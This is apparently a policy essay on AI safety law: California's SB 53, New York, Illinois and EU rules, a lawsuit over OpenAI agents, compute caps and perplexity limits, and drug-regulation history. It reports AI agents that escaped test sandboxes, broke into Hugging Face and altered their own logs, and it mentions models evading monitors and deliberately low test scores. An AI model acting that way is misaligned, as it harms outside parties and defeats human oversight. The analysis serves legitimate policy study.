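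A state spokesperson gave Mission Local a more general reason, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Legislators had narrowed the law with late amendments that restricted some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis. Without the words "death or bodily injury" in the third row, the hack would probably have been reportable.

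There are good reasons for a narrow definition. Developers try to provoke bad behaviour in testing so that they can fix it, and a law that made every failed test reportable could overwhelm a small office with paperwork and might encourage companies to test less. But unlike an ordinary failed test, the Hugging Face attack harmed an outside company that had not agreed to take part. SB 53 did not cover that attack or the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI hack.

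The EU's reporting duty is broader. Developers of models with systemic risk must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the company was required to do so, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

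In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger security throughout development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not an incident OpenAI disclosed a day before that one, in which another of its models escaped its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Nor would it cover agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems and went no further. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed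 to secure, which suggests that the state had not yet closed the gap.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, subpoenaed the company at the end of that month, and sued it on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a road or a river. Both are open standards, and neither requires that anyone has been hurt.

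Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its experiments while using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. During the investigation, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. An investigation under general consumer law therefore revealed more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public, while SB 53's reporting rule had apparently revealed none of them. Bonta still accuses the company of withholding most of the details.

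He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted one violation per loss of control, the penalties for 80 incidents would total only $400,000. But Californian courts can count differently. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for around 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a judge treated each misleading statement to each group of customers as a violation, OpenAI could face a far larger bill than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

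OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, so he is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI, but that is a weak defence if Bonta can prove that OpenAI's own statements were false.

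The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. A California appeals court accepted one against three paint companies in 2017, because lead paint they had promoted was still poisoning children in old houses. OpenAI can argue that it has repaired its test environment, leaving no continuing hazard to remove. Bonta anticipates this by pointing to attacks discovered since July. The suit shows that a state can start a case under general laws, but no court has ruled yet, so it doesn't show that those laws can control this kind of testing.

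### A cap on self-improving AI

In early December 2026, Bonta and state senator Josh Becker also introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit how much computing power the largest labs may devote to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The worry is that each generation of models might speed up work on the next until people could no longer follow it. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs could use for this work. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent reviewers would verify monthly safety reports from the labs.

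Unlike the 10²⁶ threshold, a cap of this sort would restrict what a company does, as a speed limit does. Compliance would be harder to measure than speed, however. Total computing power is fairly easy to count, since data centres record how many chips run and for how long, but it is harder to decide which jobs are self-improvement. An engineer who asks a model to fix an error in training software is surely doing ordinary programming. If the model then proposes 500 experiments, runs them overnight and leaves the engineer to read a summary, it has done most of the research. A workable rule would have to draw a line between the two, and a lab would have good reason to keep a human nominally in charge of everything so that its work did not count towards the cap.

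Reviewers would need access to job records and some of the code to verify the figures, since a chip's power use doesn't show what it is running. They would also need records that the models can't alter, given what the agents did to their logs in July.

An easier way round the cap is to buy more chips, because the cap limits only the share used for self-improvement. If the limit is 10%, a lab with a million chips may use 100,000 for self-improvement. If it buys another million to serve customers, it may use 200,000. The quarterly adjustments could correct for this if officials noticed in time, but the agency making them would need expertise that an emergency office usually lacks. Limiting the total amount of computing power instead would prevent this but would restrict the largest lab most. Either version would leave the sixth-fastest lab uncapped, and efficiency gains would let every lab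 do more research with the same chips.

Stan (2026), in *Civilizational extinction risk*, reports that Congressman Ro Khanna planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. A ban would not rely on a share that could be manipulated, but it would still need a definition of self-improvement, and criminal penalties make a vague definition more troubling.

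### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They proposed using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

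Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

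Of all the numbers discussed here, perplexity is probably the easiest to compute. It gives an exact result, a lab can track it during training, and it reflects gains from efficient training that a compute threshold would miss. Models divide text into tokens differently, so comparisons need some care, but evaluators can measure uncertainty per letter instead. The human baseline is less precise. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had people guess the next letter in a passage and estimated that their uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely letters. A limit on how far models may exceed human ability would need a narrower estimate.

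To verify the score, an outside evaluator would need fresh text that had never been online, because a model predicts memorised passages almost perfectly. The evaluator would also need the lab's cooperation to get the probabilities the unreleased model assigns to that text, which labs normally keep private.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems the strongest. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which need not make it better at predicting ordinary text. The training that doubled DeepSeek's mathematics score would probably have left its perplexity much the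 same or slightly worse. A lab close to the limit could therefore spend its money on reinforcement learning instead of better prediction, and its model would become more capable with no change in its perplexity.

Labs could add tests of what models can do, including hacking tests like the one OpenAI was running in July. Those tests measure dangerous abilities more directly, but a lab can deliberately get a low score by giving the model too little time or poor tools. Under OpenAI's proposal, officials or rival labs would also have to judge whether the safeguards at each limit were "adequate", which perplexity doesn't measure.

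## Company-written safety rules that the law makes binding

Under OpenAI's perplexity proposal, somebody would have to judge whether a lab's safeguards were adequate. American state legislators have so far left most of that judgment to the companies. California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to write their own safety policies, called frontier AI frameworks in the statutes, and can punish developers that break them. The European Union relies on similar policies but gives its regulator more power over them.

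### What SB 53 demands

California's is the only one of the three state framework duties already in force. Under the official text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

- how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
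- which safeguards it then applies
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft.

The company has to cover all ten subjects, but the act sets no minimum for any of them. A company could cover the subject of outside assessors by writing "we consult outside assessors when we think it useful." The US Department of Agriculture made meat plants write their own safety plans and could later find a plan inadequate, but California gave no agency that power over AI frameworks.

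With each new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The public cannot see those summaries, a restriction that a committee analysis for the California Legislature lists among the late changes to the bill. The company may also black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full versions for five years.

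The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The late changes cut that maximum from $10 million. The penalty applies only to large developers. The act gives smaller frontier developers some duties but sets no fine for neglecting them.

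The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. If finishing a promised safeguard caused a one-week delay to a model that earns $10 million a day, keeping the promise would cost the company $70 million. A fine of $1 million is too small by itself to make a large company wait. But the act does not define how to count violations, so a court might find many more than one, and lawsuits and bad publicity could also cost the company far more than the fine.

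No state inspector visits the companies, so California depends heavily on their staff to report broken promises. The act protects employees who report them, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility and removed protection for contractors in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer on another team who noticed that a promised safeguard was switched off would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

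### A promise to monitor a dangerous model

A company's framework might say, "Before our staff make wide use of any model we rate High for cyberattacks, we will run a monitor that checks each of its actions and can block them." If the company then trains a model that may deserve that rating, what California can punish depends on what happens next.

| What the company does | What the state can punish |
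| --- | --- |
| Rates the model High and lets staff use it widely without a monitor | Breaking its own framework |
| Publishes a report that the monitor is running when it isn't | A misleading statement, unless the company reasonably believed it |
| Runs weak tests, rates the model Medium and skips the monitor | Probably nothing, if the framework lets the company choose its tests |
| Had promised only "appropriate monitoring" | Nothing, if it has some monitoring that it can defend |
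| Rewrites the promise to exclude this model, then goes ahead | Nothing, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days |

The last row is the most surprising because, on a literal reading, the company could change its framework on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. Its report on the new model would probably reveal the change sooner, since it must summarise the steps the company took to follow its framework. But the justification does not have to persuade anybody, so a company could meet the requirement by writing that its competitors had no such monitor.

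### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A similar case arose about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI model with that rating. OpenAI wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

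The framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing the model without them. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

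OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI advertised in its safety report that GPT-5.3-Codex could take on "long-running tasks". This seems to conflict with any claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, although a model that can work for an hour under supervision may not be able to run unsupervised for days.

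Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous. A judge would have to decide what a company meant by a sentence that it wrote and could have worded differently. Under SB 53, courts must interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes, which might favour the stricter reading, but no court has yet had to apply that rule to a company's framework.

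If OpenAI had added the words "in conjunction with" to its framework a week before the release, the Midas Project would have had little to allege, but the model would have been just as dangerous. The Midas Project also thought that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. That is a reasonable standard of conduct, but a modest one for a safety law to set.

### What the state did about it

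The attorney general's office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. He relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI in November over its escaped models, so the courts have not yet tested whether California can enforce a framework against the company that wrote it.

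The July escape raised a second question about OpenAI's framework, which has a level above High called Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, explains that a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

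Several safety campaigners thought that the models that broke into Hugging Face met this definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that a plain reading suggested this, but noticed a possible loophole. The definition covers flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside the company could tell whether the models had found any of the most serious kind. OpenAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about the rating, but promised a technical report.

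In August OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. The company said its new safeguards came with "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

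This is perhaps the best evidence so far that a company-written rule can hold a company back, since OpenAI's framework called for a halt and some work did stop. But outsiders cannot see how much stopped, and "some internal work" may be much less than "further development". OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful that month, because its models had just attacked another company and state attorneys general had warned in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that they intended "decisive action".

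It is unclear which of a company's promises the act makes binding. *Fortune*'s February article described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, while its July article called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. SB 53 binds a company to the framework it publishes under the act, but a company can publish more than one safety policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. On that reading, this did not change the document that California can enforce. If the promise had been in that document, SB 53 would have required only a published explanation, which Anthropic gave anyway.

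### New York and Illinois

New York copied most of California's scheme. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the legislature's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she accepted leaves most of the specifics to companies.

The New York State Senate's enacted *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law in some useful ways. A framework must describe the company's methods "in detail", and companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will run the scheme and can write regulations. It could therefore define how much detail is enough and reject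 frameworks that contain only generalities.

Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York. The requirement is closer to registering a business than to premarket approval, because the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the office doesn't assess any model. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

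In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the company has "substantially complied", where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

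An auditor with that access could have asked OpenAI for the autonomy tests behind its claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, which the Midas Project could not do. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, as it does with its financial auditors, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The act limits this by banning financial ties between the two and any fee that depends on the findings. The company may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents.

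The audit covers compliance only. If a framework promised "appropriate monitoring" and the company had some, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

### The European code

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that explains how to do this, and the European Commission published it. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show another way of complying with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

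Signatories also write their own frameworks, but the code limits what they can put in them. They must define levels of risk in advance, explain which levels they would accept and why, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. They must give the Commission's AI Office the full framework, including any update, within five working days of finalising it, so a company that weakened its promise about monitoring would have to show the regulator the new version within that time. They must also give the office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market.

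Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

| | Framework duty begins | Who checks | Maximum fine | Can officials act on a weak promise? |
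| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York | January 2027 | New state office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Perhaps, if it lacks detail |
| Illinois | January 2028 | Yearly auditor, state emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No |
| European Union | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, by ordering changes to the model or its safeguards |

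The EU's powers were four months old in early December 2026. The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and consider the reply before fining it, so a fine by then would have been remarkably quick. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but most communication between the office and the companies is confidential. It is therefore too early to tell whether the threat of a €600 million fine makes companies write better frameworks or follow them more strictly.

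### What companies changed

SB 53's preamble acknowledges that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry practice, and New York's says so in nearly the same words. Both add that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The acts also let a company meet the reporting duty with a system card, the safety report that many developers already published with a new model. Full compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the laws had changed what companies do.

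Before SB 53, companies sometimes published safety reports late. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing it that July. SB 53 now requires a report by the time a model is released. xAI's delay would probably have broken that rule. Google might have had a defence, because it called its early release experimental and the act exempts releases whose main purpose is development or evaluation. OpenAI published its GPT-5.3-Codex report promptly, as the law requires, but it had usually done so before SB 53.

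The quarterly summaries of internal risk are new and may be the most valuable part of SB 53, since the July escape happened during internal testing, but only officials can read them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymised annual report on incidents that meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. That report will be of limited use if most serious events fall outside that definition, as the Hugging Face attack did.

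The laws may also make companies more cautious about what they promise, because a precise commitment now exposes them to a lawsuit and a vague one does not. OpenAI faced a dispute in February because its framework was specific enough for outsiders to compare with what the company had done. After that dispute, a company lawyer would probably recommend words such as "appropriate" and "where feasible". It is too soon to say whether frameworks are becoming vaguer, but comparing successive versions would be a good way to find out.

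### Trust but verify

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's approach as "trust but verify" in a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may expose people to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the act lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

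Vehicle law gives this argument some support, since NHTSA's hasty truck-brake standard probably made some trucks more dangerous. A premature rule on how to monitor AI agents could similarly go wrong by requiring a method that next year's models can evade.

Critics object that companies set their own safety standards. Johnston complained that SB 53 asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and change it as needed. Moses (2026) argues in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release, and that companies' risk reports consistently understate threats and leave out important incidents. The subpoena that led OpenAI to tell Bonta about dozens of unpublicised losses of control suggests that Moses is at least partly right about the reports.

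Supporters can reply that SB 53 is a first step. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that it should not be the last law on the subject, and that California needs better ways to evaluate models. Supporters can also point out that the February allegation was possible only because OpenAI had to publish its framework and follow it. Both points are fair, but they defend the "trust" half of the scheme better than the "verify" half. In February, the Midas Project used public documents to check whether OpenAI had broken its promise, and could not settle the question.

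California is slowly adding more verification. Moses describes two new laws. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due in May 2027, and the other sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, whether to require independent verification, place auditors inside the companies and give the state emergency shutdown powers.

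Another objection to stricter verification is its cost. When OpenAI asked California in August to require monitoring during training and testing, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such costs could become a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones. He also said the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument about costs a year earlier, when it was lobbying for fewer state rules and told Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb them.

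SB 53's coverage threshold partly addresses this, because a developer with under $500 million in revenue needs no framework. Companies just above the threshold have a stronger complaint. A monitoring system that costs $50 million a year would take about 8% of the revenue of a company earning $600 million, but only 0.25% of the revenue of one earning $20 billion. Monitoring might cost less for companies that do less computing, which would narrow the gap, but small companies also need engineers who understand the system.

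## The regulatory flight argument, tested on drugs and cars

Companies that face an expensive safety law often warn that it will drive them away. Drugs and cars are good industries for testing that warning, because strict and lenient jurisdictions have regulated them at the same time for decades, and economists have measured how much business moved.

### Four ways to leave

People use "flight" for four different events. One is a company moving its headquarters, as Tesla did when it left California for Texas in 2021. Tesla kept its Californian factory and continued to sell cars in the state, so a judge there could still threaten its sales licence four years later. Another is a company moving its research or testing, which takes skilled jobs away but may not affect customers.

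The other two events affect customers directly, though a governor may worry most about losing a headquarters. A company may launch a product elsewhere first, making people in the strict place wait, or it may never sell it to them. *Regulation and Drug Development* (Wardell and Lasagna, 1975) reports that the makers of sulthiamine, an epilepsy drug, sold it in Britain but not in the United States.

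The argument that strict law causes flight, and that this is a reason to avoid strict law, needs four premises:

1. A strict safety law adds cost or delay.
2. The burden depends on where a company works, not where it sells, so the company can escape by moving.
3. Moving costs less than complying.
4. The move leaves people worse off.

Strict laws usually add costs, but their opponents can overstate how much, because companies would have taken some of the same precautions anyway. An executive at Eli Lilly argued that drug companies would have adopted better tests for toxicity and birth defects without a legal requirement, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, treat such voluntary testing as a serious rival to regulation in explaining the rising cost of new drugs.

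Most product-safety laws apply to whatever a company sells in a country, so the argument's claim about location is wrong for them. A carmaker that moves its factory from Michigan to Mexico must still pass the same crash tests to sell cars in Michigan. The FDA long refused to accept foreign trials as proof, so a drug company that moved its trials to Britain would have had to repeat them in the United States. Other rules depend on location, such as limits on a factory's smoke or permits to test cars on a state's roads.

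Moving costs far more for some activities than for others. Suppose complying costs a company $2 million a year, while moving its factory would cost $30 million. The move would take 15 years to pay for itself, and the new jurisdiction may tighten its own rules before then.

Whether people end up worse off when regulation keeps a product off the market depends on the product. American patients lost out when a company withheld a useful drug, but they benefited greatly when the FDA's delay kept thalidomide out of pharmacies.

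### Britain's head start on new medicines

In the 1970s the best evidence for regulatory flight came from drugs. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs that reached each country from 1962 to 1971. At the start of that period the United States had just begun to require proof that drugs work, while Britain did not formally require it until 1971.

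Of the 180 drugs Wardell compared, 82 reached both Britain and the United States. Companies launched 43 of these in Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 in the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in the same year. Another 77 drugs were on sale only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. He called the American delay the "drug lag".

Some of the missing drugs were important. Propranolol, which slows the heart, went on sale in Britain about three years before it reached the United States. FDA at first approved it only for relatively minor uses, and did not approve it for angina, the chest pain of heart disease, until five years later. Wardell and a colleague, Louis Lasagna, also estimated that sedatives and sleeping pills had accidentally killed at least 3,700 Americans over five years in which British doctors could prescribe a much safer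 type of sleeping pill. They thought about a third of the deaths from sleeping pills were preventable, assuming American doctors would have switched as fast as doctors in New Zealand, where a national poisons centre had urged them to.

Wardell's count has some weaknesses as evidence against the 1962 law. It begins in 1962, so it can't show whether Britain already led before the law changed. It also gives every drug equal weight, and some of the 77 available only in Britain may have done little good, since nobody had to prove they worked.

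Wardell and Lasagna argued that new drugs had caused little harm in Britain compared with old ones. But British doctors had been prescribing practolol, a relative of propranolol, since 1970, and the United States never approved it. The drug damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975, the year their book came out.

### How much of the decline came from the law?

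Companies introduced 233 new drugs in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed the whole drop on the 1962 law. He used figures for 1948 to 1962 on prescriptions and spending on doctors to forecast how many new drugs companies would introduce after 1962, then counted the entire shortfall as the law's effect.

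Grabowski and colleagues objected that this method counts the effects of everything else that changed at about the same time as effects of the law. Thalidomide had made doctors and drug companies more cautious, and researchers may already have found the drugs that were easiest to find.

Peltzman also concluded that the law had kept few bad drugs off the market, because experts judged fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. In its review of older products, FDA judged about three in ten ineffective. The two figures are hard to compare because FDA reviewed every kind of product, not just new chemicals, and failed those that nobody had tested properly.

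Grabowski and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect by using Britain as a comparison. They calculated how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and launched at home for every $1 million spent on research, in 1963 dollars.

| Period | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

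Between the first period and 1966–70, research output per dollar fell almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. Researchers in both countries may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had frightened both countries, so the British fall roughly indicates what would have happened without the American law. On that assumption, a new American drug would have cost about $12 million in research by the late 1960s, compared with the actual cost of about $26 million.

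More detailed calculations suggest that the law raised the cost to between 1.8 and 2.3 times its previous level. This is probably a cautious estimate, because Britain had also tightened its rules a little in 1963 and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in America. After Britain began requiring proof that drugs work in 1971, its output per dollar fell by more than half, while America's fell by about a quarter.

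The British figures cover only two years before the American law, so an unusually good 1960 or 1961 for British laboratories would distort the result. Part of the higher cost per drug pays for the trials that identify useless drugs, which was the purpose of the law.

The study is good evidence for the first premise, that strict law adds cost, but weaker evidence of flight. It does show that American companies moved more research abroad in the 1970s and launched a growing share of their discoveries in Britain before, or instead of, the United States. One cause was a rule that depended on where a drug was made. American law made it hard to export a drug still under FDA review, so a company that wanted to sell it abroad first had good reason to make it there too.

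### What happened when companies paid for reviewers

The FDA took about seven months to approve a new drug before 1962 and about 27 months by 1967. *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* (Olson 2002) reports an average of roughly two and a half years from 1980 to 1992. AIDS activists and drug companies both campaigned for faster decisions.

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies had to pay a fee with each application, and FDA used the money to hire reviewers. In return, it promised to act on 90% of the most important applications within six months and 90% of the others within a year. Rejecting a drug counted as acting on its application. The programme expired every five years, so the agency had to show results to keep it.

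The fee was about $896,000 by 2007. A drug with annual sales of $1 billion brings in that much in under eight hours, so even a large fee costs a successful company much less than a month's delay.

Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They were already falling slowly and would have reached 20.4 months on that trend. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, therefore attribute about two-thirds of the improvement to user fees. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications and found that every 100 extra staff shortened a review by 3.3 months. They also found that the amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. The average is now about ten months, according to *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), an article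 from the think tank ITIF that argues for keeping the fees.

The drug lag then reversed. *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009) traced where companies first launched 318 drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2001.

| When the company applied to FDA | Share launched first in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Before the fees | 27% |
| First five years of fees | 40% |
| From late 1997 | 58% |

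In 2025 FDA approved 46 new drugs, 32 of which (70%) had not yet been approved anywhere else, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). That figure counts approvals rather than launches, so it doesn't exactly continue Olson's series. The European Union's regulator recommended 38 new drugs that year (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2026).

Olson estimated that each month cut from the review made an American first launch about one percentage point more likely, and that shorter reviews account for 14 points of the increase. Other changes during the programme seemed to matter more. FDA met companies more often while they were planning trials, and the average time in human testing fell from 7.2 years to 5.5. But she measured these changes by the number of years since the programme began, so her estimate of their effect could include anything else that sped up American launches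 in the 1990s. Her data also leave out drugs that FDA was still reviewing at the end of 2001, which makes the last years look better than they were.

Price controls are another possible explanation, since companies tend to launch later in countries that cap drug prices, and the United States mostly didn't. But they can't explain the reversal by themselves, because American prices were also uncapped in the 1970s, when Britain was getting drugs first.

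### The threshold or the queue

If the requirement to prove that a drug works had caused the lag, the lag should have ended once Britain adopted the same requirement in 1971. It had shrunk in some areas, such as antibiotics, by 1974. But Kaitin and colleagues (1989) found in *The drug lag* that from 1977 to 1987 companies still introduced 114 drugs in Britain first and 41 in the United States first. The average lag was no shorter in the second half of that period than in the first.

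The gap closed after the FDA had more reviewers and a deadline. The 1997 provision on single trials also loosened the standard of proof somewhat, but most of the fall in approval times came earlier. This suggests slow review was the main cause of the later lag.

FDA's performance also varied under the same statute. It approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept reaching the British market, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. The article credits new managers in the responsible FDA division with helping to clear the backlog.

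Excessive caution probably contributed as well. An official who approves a dangerous drug may face a congressional hearing, but few people notice the patients who die waiting for a good one. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, examines the opposite case and estimates that the quick approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

Faster review also affects research. *FDA New Drug Approval Times, Prescription Drug User Fees* links a 10% cut in approval time to 1.7% more spending on drug research, so the 42% fall in approval time between 1991 and 2002 would imply about 7% more. Chorniy and Bailey found that three extra months of review was associated with one fewer drug in development for that type of illness. But some illnesses are harder to treat, which could both slow reviews and discourage research.

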